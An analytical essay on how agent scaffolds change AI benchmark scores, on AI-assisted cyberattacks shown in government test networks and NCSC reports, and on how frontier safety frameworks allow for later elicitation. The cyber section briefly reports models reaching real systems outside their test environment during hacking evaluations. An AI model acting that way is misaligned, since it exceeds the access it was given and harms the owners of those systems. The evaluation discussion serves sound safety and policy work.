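Some of the largest gaps come from tools. A model that can't reach the web can't look up a fact there, however its steps are organised. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent research, collects published results for GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The model completed 13 percent of the tasks by itself and 55 percent in the best scaffold. Studies that keep the tools the same in every scaffold will usually find smaller effects, as on GAIA.

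No scaffold can help much when a model already scores near a benchmark's maximum. Under every scaffold, GLM-5.3 failed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only 3 or 4 percentage points to its best score.

Shares of variance also look small even when the gap in scores is large. Suppose a model solves 56 percent of tasks in one scaffold and 84 percent in another, as Opus did on GAIA. It solves 70 percent on average, so the variance of its successes and failures is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Each score is 14 points from the average, so the scaffold accounts for 0.14² = 0.0196 of this variance, or 9 percent. If the scores were 90 and 97 percent, the share would be only 2 percent. Scaffolds therefore matter more on SWE-Bench Pro V2 than their 0.3 percent share suggests, but the model's share there was nine times as large.

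The same improvement can look very different when measured by accuracy than by cost. Spending more on a run usually raises accuracy slowly. If accuracy rises by 2 points each time spending doubles, a scaffold that adds 14 points at the same cost can also match the old accuracy at 1/128 of the cost. But on benchmarks where the model can already solve nearly every task, the scaffold may only reduce the cost.

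### The answer depends on the benchmark

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether a change of scaffold would change which model looks best. They calculated this separately for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 when two scaffolds put the models in the same order and close to 0 when the order in one reveals little about the order in the other. With a large number of tasks it comes to

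reliability = M / (M + F),

where M is the variance in how good the models are across all scaffolds, and F is the variance in how well particular models fit particular scaffolds. If M is 4 and F is 1, reliability is 0.8. If the models are nearly equal in general ability and M is 1 while F is 4, it is 0.2.

The estimates ranged from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. They are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The plausible range is almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real.

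Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's ranking of models would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, because more tasks do not average out a poor match between a model and the scaffold. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above on every benchmark. These leaderboards are therefore more trustworthy for choosing a product than for judging which company has the best model.

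Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that models and scaffolds were about equally likely to contribute more to differences in performance. Gundlach and colleagues used the same leaderboard but adjusted for price, and found that scaffolds contribute more. Hardy and colleagues also found that scaffolds probably have a greater effect than models on which tasks an agent solves, even when the overall score stays the same.

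### Whether better models need less scaffold

Published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by people, suggest that scaffolds now matter less. The table uses figures collected by Guo and colleagues and leaves out the AI companies' own scaffolds. The last column divides the odds of success in the best scaffold by the odds in the worst, because the same gap in points is harder to produce when scores are already high. For example, GPT-4o's odds were 38.8 to 61.2 in its best scaffold and 23.2 to 76.8 in its worst.

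| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 points | 1.0 |

The odds ratio falls along with the gap, so high scores alone don't explain the narrowing. The strongest model also did nearly as well in mini-swe-agent, a program of roughly 100 lines, as in OpenHands, which has a web browser and many other tools. In 2024 a carefully designed interface beat a plain command line by 7 points, but by the time of Opus 4.5 a plain command line worked almost as well as a more elaborate scaffold.

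But these results come from many teams that used different settings, and later models were tested in fewer scaffolds, which by itself shrinks the gap. Settings can matter more than the scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent in mini-swe-agent with extended reasoning and 74.4 percent with a medium amount.

The gap between scaffolds shows little sign of narrowing on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Among 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9 to 49.6 percent. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4 to 80.2 percent, and Opus 4.6 from 58.0 to 76.4. This comparison is also uncontrolled, and some teams may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark, which would widen the gaps.

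Better models raised scores on Terminal-Bench by more than better scaffolds did. In Codex, GPT-5 solved 49.6 percent of tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 62.9 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 82.2 percent. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, released within five months of each other, is almost as large as the median gap between the best and worst scaffold. On this benchmark, using a good scaffold instead of a bad one therefore produced the same result several months earlier.

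Opus did almost equally well on GAIA with either way of organising its planning, but much worse with the ReAct scaffold's tools. This suggests that stronger models need less help with planning and checking their work, but still need search tools and permission to use them. If so, as models improve, scaffolds will matter less on tasks that need only a command line, but will still matter on tasks that depend on access to outside systems. The GAIA study can't confirm this, because the tools and the loop changed together. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter at least as much as they do now, though they grant that future models might build whatever tools they need.

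### Models trained inside their own scaffold

In December 2025 the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported results that contradicted its assumption that one scaffold would serve all models fairly. In CORE-Agent, the team's scaffold for CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent, below the 51 percent of the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that Claude Code did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the switch raised Opus 4.5's score to 78 percent, and that correcting grading errors raised it to 95 percent. Claude Code also raised the scores of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, by 14 and 18 points, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

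The team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either would fit with Opus 4.5 doing worse than its predecessor in CORE-Agent. That result also shows how an unsuitable scaffold can make an improved model look worse than the one before it.

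This reordering seems to conflict with the finding that CORE-Bench Hard ranks models more consistently across scaffolds than any other benchmark on the leaderboard. The rankings are probably consistent because the leaderboard includes many models from several companies, some much weaker than others, and a weak model stays near the bottom in any scaffold. Among strong models of similar ability, the scaffold can easily determine the order.

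Gundlach and colleagues suggest how a company could gain from training a model and a scaffold together. It can run its model in its own scaffold millions of times during training and reward the runs that succeed, so that the model learns to use those tools. It can then change the scaffold to suit the new model and repeat. Cursor already trains its Composer model this way. Outsiders would struggle to copy the result because they can't retrain the company's model. Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether Anthropic has gained from doing this.

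Other results suggest that the advantage is not general. METR found no benefit from Claude Code with Opus 4.5, the pair that did so well on CORE-Bench. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Code was the worst scaffold for Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini CLI was the worst for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on SWE-bench Verified, AI companies report scores for recent Claude and Gemini models in their own scaffolds that are about 2 to 4 points above the best scores in open scaffolds. Part of that lead may come from using more computing power on each task.

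A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model, only one of them trained for the company's scaffold. OpenAI has such a pair in GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex. Both could run in Codex and in ReAct. If GPT-5-Codex gained much more from Codex than GPT-5 did, training would explain the difference. If both gained equally, Codex would be the better scaffold. METR tested GPT-5 in Codex but not GPT-5-Codex. It thinks GPT-5-Codex might do better there, but doubts that its time horizon would be more than twice as long.

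Training a model inside a scaffold can also eliminate the wait for the complement. Someone who builds a scaffold for an existing model starts after the model's release and needs days or weeks, while a company that trains the two together can release them on the same day. Guo and colleagues expect the process to continue in rounds, with models learning the planning and error-checking that scaffolds used to supply, and each new model then needing a different scaffold. Independent developers would have to rebuild their scaffolds after each release, and might find, as with CORE-Agent, that instructions written for the last model hold back the next one.

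## AI-assisted cyberattacks

A criminal with access to a capable AI model still needs software that lets the model act on a network, cheap computing, and a way to make money from a break-in. If attackers took as long to assemble these complements as manufacturers took to redesign their factories, a dangerous capability could exist for years before it did much harm. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In a government test, newer models succeeded where an older one always failed, but the rise in real attacks that autumn came from cheap tools and old weaknesses.

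### A test network with no planted weakness

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, which a model must break into without human help. The designers left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but left none in Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, reviewed the design.

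AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never got in, but GPT-6.2 Astra got in every time when AISI tested it four months later, in November. If AISI gave all three models the same scaffold and budget, the difference in results came from the models themselves. If it did not, the result is weaker evidence that the newer model is more capable. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

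Still, neither budget nor scaffold seems likely to explain the whole gap. In the institute's earlier ranges, giving a model ten times as many tokens improved its performance by up to 59 percent. New models made a larger difference. On a simulated 32-step attack with a fixed budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later. Scaffolding gave GPT-4o a large gain on WebArena, but that gain fell well short of a jump from no successes to all.

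The newer models also supplied some of their own complements. According to AISI, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools as they went, which it had not seen in its ranges before. To the extent that models can do this, attackers don't have to wait for someone else to build the tools.

### How small gains produce a sudden jump

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at many of the separate tasks that make up an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares it with the newer GPT-6 Astra on short challenges. The paper reports average success rates in simulated network attacks of 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In finding and exploiting software flaws, the rates were 85 and 100 percent.

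These modest-looking differences compound over the steps of an attack. If an attack takes 20 steps and any failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 85 percent of the time completes 4 percent of its attempts. At 94 percent a step it completes 29 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 82 percent. Real agents can retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, slow progress on individual steps can cause a sudden rise in completed attacks, even without a new scaffold or product.

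People can complement a model by doing the steps it can't. If a model can do 19 of the 20 steps in an attack, someone who can do the other one can finish it. The next model may do that step too, which would matter most to attackers who lack the skill. The title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* refers to that possibility. Until recently, attackers' weakness at some steps protected many networks.

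### From a test network to a real company

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the Zero Energy result. AISI switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse or limit help with hacking. An error in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

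The absence of defenders is probably the most important limit. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. A model that takes 15 hours to get through it might not have that long in a company with a good security team. Irregular's results suggest that newer models have improved less at avoiding detection. On tasks that tested this, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target. RAND wants future tests to include active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly every test that lacks them.

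AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test requires.

Most people can't use the model that AISI tested, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on hacking help and reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved. Access is a complement that the developer controls, as it was with GPT-3's waiting list. That control weakens once somebody releases a comparable open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or cut off people who run a model on their own computers. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

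### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used hacking scaffolds that security testers had developed to check their clients' defences, and combined them with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such scaffold in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

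According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The tools did make the attacks faster, more thorough, more persistent and cheaper. This is the best evidence in the cyber case for the strong form of the complements argument, because the techniques and weaknesses already existed, and attacks increased when people packaged the techniques in software that a model could run.

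A tool that adds no new technique can still cause many more attacks by making them cheaper. Suppose an attempt on a company costs a criminal $20,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. Only targets worth more than $200,000 are then profitable. If software cuts the cost to $500 and the odds stay the same, the threshold falls to $5,000, and poorly secured small firms that were previously unprofitable to attack become targets. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has similarly said that attackers can now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

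But the models may have mattered more than the NCSC's description suggests. With a lag of four to seven months, the open-weight models available in September were about as good as closed models from February to May. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network with a planted route. An attacker pairing a scaffold with an open-weight model in September could therefore have had a much better model than in the spring. If so, the price of attacks fell partly because more capable models had become openly available. The timing fits this explanation and the spread of scaffolds equally well, and the NCSC credits both.

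The rise may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. The NCSC says the scaffolds are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and investigators who have learned to recognise them will find AI in attacks they would earlier have attributed to people.

A single break-in rarely shows how much AI contributed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test environment during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic methods that any intruder might have used. An investigator could reasonably say that AI added nothing to such a break-in, because the methods were so basic, or that it added everything, because nobody else had tried them. The answer depends on how soon a person would have tried them, which is seldom known.

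### Patching as a complement

Defenders have had AI models for as long as attackers, and the NCSC says that organisations could have prevented nearly every attack it has seen by following established good practice. The harm from AI-assisted attacks therefore also depends on how quickly organisations install software updates, replace old equipment and hire people who can do this work.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a software fix after its release, with 10 days for testing and 20 for getting approval and scheduling downtime. If attackers need 40 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company installs the fix in time. If AI cuts that to 5 days, the company is exposed for 25. An AI tool that halves the testing time reduces the exposure only to 20 days. Even instant testing would leave 15 days of exposure because, as in the five-step job, the tool speeds up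 only one part of the work, and approval and scheduling still take 20 days.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave the fullest explanation of why that limit is hard to change in *One does not simply defend agentically*. He borrowed security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker gets a clear signal when something works, which suits an automated system that learns by trial and error, but a defender seldom does, since a quiet month may mean good security or good luck. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a faulty update can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

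Heaton, a technology adviser, gives everyday examples of what delays defenders in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (2026): getting money to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for updates, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Casey Ellis, a security entrepreneur, writes in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026) that an attacker's model needs no approval board or budget for the next financial year. He describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software there depends on something older than the iPhone. Some of these delays are sensible, since replacing that computer overnight might leave the airport without flights the next morning.

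### What happened when the British government tried it

In mid-2026 Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave staff from nine government organisations access to leading models and asked them to look for flaws in the government's public code. It described the results in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The teams met weekly and built their own tools. One team passed each project through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's conclusions, and then had a person check every line. Another ran conventional scanning software first and had a model investigate what it flagged.

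The teams recorded 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 a finding. Other protections already covered some of the flaws, but the teams also found critical ones that nobody had known about. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The centre concluded that "the model matters less than how it's used", because many models scan code about equally well when the software around them is good. The comparison was not controlled, since each team built different tools, but Irregular found something similar. It reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success.

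The choice of model seems to have decided everything in Zero Energy but not here, because the tasks differ. A team scanning code can divide the work into small pieces, check each answer and discard the bad ones, so a good scaffold makes up for a weaker model. An agent alone in an unfamiliar network has to get a long series of decisions right. Attackers who look for common weaknesses across thousands of targets are doing something closer to scanning code, which may be why cheap models were enough for them in the autumn.

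The agents found possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to join the ordinary queue for repair. That queue will probably grow. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC has warned organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws. In December, iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reported on a later trial across 18 departments, which covered twice as many organisations as the earlier one and found about three times as many flaws.

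Review is a common obstacle to sharing code with AI companies, but departments in the trial needed little extra review because their code was already public. Private code needs more review, and the centre plans to include it in the next phase.

### Whether attackers adapt faster

The evidence so far suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short run. Once one group has a working scaffold, others can copy it without retraining staff or consulting an auditor. In late September 2026, Martin reported no rise in attacks comparable with the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Only two months later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. Chismon expects AI-assisted attacks to keep growing as long as automated defence can't keep pace.

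The record rate of fixes shows that some defenders also move fast. A software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers, much as a few programmers can write a scaffold that anyone can use. Each customer then has to install the fix on its own systems, under its own rules, which is closer to workflow redesign. The delay in defence is therefore mostly in the organisations that use software rather than those that write it. Letting makers install fixes directly would remove some of the delay, but could break many customers' systems at once.

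Attackers also have slow steps to complete before they can profit from a break-in, such as moving stolen money or finding a buyer for stolen data. No cyber range measures how much AI shortens those steps. Defenders have some advantages that could last, such as approved access to more permissive models and the right to inspect their own systems. But they lose much of the benefit if they leave repairs unfinished. RAND observed one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had made on the same target, so a partly repaired system may be easier to attack the next time.

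Letting AI act on its own is the complement that would help defenders most, since it would remove the wait for approval. Computer Weekly reports that the British government is planning a system called Cyber Shield, in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem. He advises organisations to begin with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge each further step partly by how easily they could reverse it.

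OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, and its developer could not withdraw it. The lag could be longer, because AISI measured it on earlier models, before the jump that Zero Energy revealed. A large organisation that acted on the four-month estimate in December would have about three months to speed up its updates, which is less time than AISI spent building the test network.

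## How capability tests allow for scaffolds not yet built

AI companies test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Testers can only use the scaffolds that exist at the time. People keep building better ones after the release, so a model that couldn't complete an attack in March may manage it in September with no change to the model itself.

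A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the model's limits or withdraw it when a new scaffold appears, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. Its decision to publish has to remain sound for every scaffold that anyone builds for as long as people use the model.

Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training, to get a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with better elicitation.

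### One model on both sides of a threshold

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.2 percent in the best public scaffold. Scaffolds like that usually use more computing on each task and include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

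Suppose a company had decided that any model solving half of these tasks needs extra safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls 17 points short with the simple scaffold, so the company would release it without them, even though the same model scores 12 points above the threshold with the better scaffold. SWE-bench measures ordinary programming, but a threshold on a hacking test could fail in the same way.

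The company could add a safety margin by acting well before a model reaches 50 percent. The company should act at 21 percent if a better scaffold always adds 29 points, at 27 percent if the scaffold always multiplies the score by 1.9, and at 23 percent if it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. But all three figures depend on knowing the score with the better scaffold, which the tester doesn't have.

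A margin measured on one model may also be wrong for the next. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54 percent of the tasks with a simple scaffold and 87 percent with the best one. They warned that this might be too cautious because it left out recent gains from using more computing on each answer. Opus 4.5 solved 77 to 78 percent with either a simple or an elaborate scaffold. A 29-point margin would have been far too large for it on this benchmark, though on GAIA's harder questions the choice of scaffold still changed the newer Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points.

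A small gap can also mean that few people have tried to widen it. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecasts for simple and strong elicitation were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into Cybench than into SWE-bench. People have probably also put less effort into eliciting the most dangerous abilities, since no public leaderboard rewards making a model better at designing a biological weapon.

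Model rankings would be easier to rely on than scores, at least on some benchmarks. Starace cites Ndzomga's study of 33 scaffolds, in which the ranking of the models stayed stable while their scores became harder to predict. But a safety threshold is a score, so a stable ranking doesn't help the company decide whether a model has crossed it.

### Getting more out of a model

The easiest method is prompting, such as telling the model to plan a strategy or break the task into parts. Tools such as a command line or internet access let the model carry out steps that it could only describe with prompting alone.

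Repeated attempts help when success is easy to recognise. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10 percent, ten tries give 65 percent and twenty give 88 percent. An attacker trying to break into a server learns at once which try worked. A novice who asks for twenty versions of a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell which one is right, so repetition helps less there.

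A scaffold combines these methods and can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model itself. Testers might train it on solved problems from the field they are testing, or train it not to refuse requests. Attackers can do the same if they have the weights or if the company sells fine-tuning.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses all of these methods. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times as much computing for training, and describes how to run elicitation experiments. A team chooses a baseline, decides how it will analyse the results and runs a small pilot. It looks for gross failures, such as a tool the model can't operate, and fixes them before measuring anything. It also records the methods that didn't work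 so colleagues don't repeat them.

The team also tunes and scores on separate tasks, because elicitation can overstate an ability as well as understate it. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50 percent. Chance alone moves each result by about 7 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 63 percent. On 50 new tasks, the same prompt would score about 50 percent.

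How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on whom they are worried about. A beginner may manage a good prompt, while a criminal group can download a scaffold and a state could fine-tune a stolen model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore suggests testing the risk from beginners with prompts taken from recorded conversations with beginners. To test the upper limit, the institute's researchers want a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the power to switch safeguards off, and a way to fine-tune.

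### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model above the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model above the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI promises to approximate what the relevant attacker could get out of the model. Its testers use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model.

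OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", but sets no numerical margin for later scaffolds. OpenAI says it will watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. It also tests again after a significant change to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding a major feature. OpenAI makes those changes itself, but when an outsider publishes a better scaffold, a new test depends on OpenAI's staff noticing the scaffold and deciding that it matters.

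In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had first judged only that Astra might reach that level, then ran more tests. It based its conclusion on what the model could do "with the right tools and access", and reached it three months before the UK institute published Astra's results on Zero Energy. The framework's approach worked much as intended for a model that OpenAI still controlled.

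According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test.

### The European Code and other companies' policies

Companies wrote the first of these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers now build on them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly include such frameworks in reporting requirements. AI companies can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

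OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company means to meet the Code and a similar Californian law. It promises state-of-the-art tests and "appropriate safety margins", and again treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. As an example of a margin, it says the company has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The example doesn't include a number. This is a sensible way to handle unknown scaffolds if testers are honest about how much they can't rule out.

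For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its report on the risks. It will decide sooner if further training changes the model, if new links to OpenAI's own systems raise the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

The six-month check is the trigger most likely to catch a scaffold built by an outsider, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI doing anything first. But OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and it doesn't specify whether a better scaffold counts as a material change. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer than another. With new models arriving every few months, OpenAI could skip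 many of these updates.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Their early policies called for retesting at fixed intervals to catch later improvements. In 2023 Anthropic planned a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A year later it changed the three-month interval to six months. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with tests designed to give warning before a model reached a threshold. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals may no longer apply.

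Unlike OpenAI's approach, testing at set intervals does not require anyone to notice a new scaffold. But scaffolds may advance quickly between tests. In the autumn of 2026, attackers' use of ready-made scaffolds rose markedly within about two months.

METR also found that xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, relied much more heavily on benchmark scores than most companies. Policies like these are the most exposed to the SWE-bench problem, because a weak scaffold alone can keep a model's score below the threshold. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI a failing grade for overall safety. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and involved more outside testers.

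### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes using safety cases, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

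A safety case could account for future scaffolds by stating what it assumes about them. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe to release because it solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the danger level is 50 percent, and no known scaffold has added more than 25 points to a similar model. If somebody then publishes a scaffold that adds 35 points, the argument no longer holds, and readers can see which assumption failed. OpenAI has promised in its governance framework to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For this to help with scaffolds, OpenAI would have to include new scaffolds among those conditions and check for them regularly.

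### Which test answers which question

Much confusion about test results comes from using one kind of test to answer another kind of question.

| Question | Suitable test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What could a skilled attacker get from the model? | Best effort in several scaffolds, with refusals removed | Stopping after one scaffold |
| What will the product do in normal use? | The released product, with its own tools and safeguards | Treating the result as the model's limit |
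| What will people achieve with it? | A trial of people working with and without the model | Testing the model alone |

The best single scaffold's score may still underestimate the upper limit. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, one scaffold solves tasks 1 to 6 and another solves tasks 4 to 9. Each scores 60 percent, but an attacker who can try both will solve 90 percent. Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves even when its overall score stays the same, so such underestimates could be common. Testers should report the share of tasks that at least one scaffold solved, alongside each scaffold's own score.

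Testing the released product measures a narrower risk, the one that remains with the company's filters and limits in place, which customers and regulators also want to know. Those filters and limits can lower the risk a great deal while they work. The result applies only until the company changes the product.

Trials with people are the only direct way to learn what users achieve with a model, and the Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed how far a model's own score can overstate it. In its work on misuse, UK AISI compares people using AI with people using existing tools such as internet search. These trials are slow and can't cover every danger, so UK AISI uses them to find the level of model ability that should cause concern, then tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests. This method assumes that a given score continues to correspond to the same amount of help. A better interface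 could make that assumption false. Google's symptom checkers, for example, became more accurate just by asking more questions.

### Published research trails the best models

Policymakers also rely on academic studies, which often test weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared each tested model with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

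The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. But only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which model they choose, so the typical gap is probably between 3.52 and 10.45 points.

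Part of this lag arises because companies release several new models while researchers finish a study and wait for publication. Part arises because researchers choose a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Papers also leave out the settings. Of the papers on reasoning models with full text, 21.2 percent reported whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

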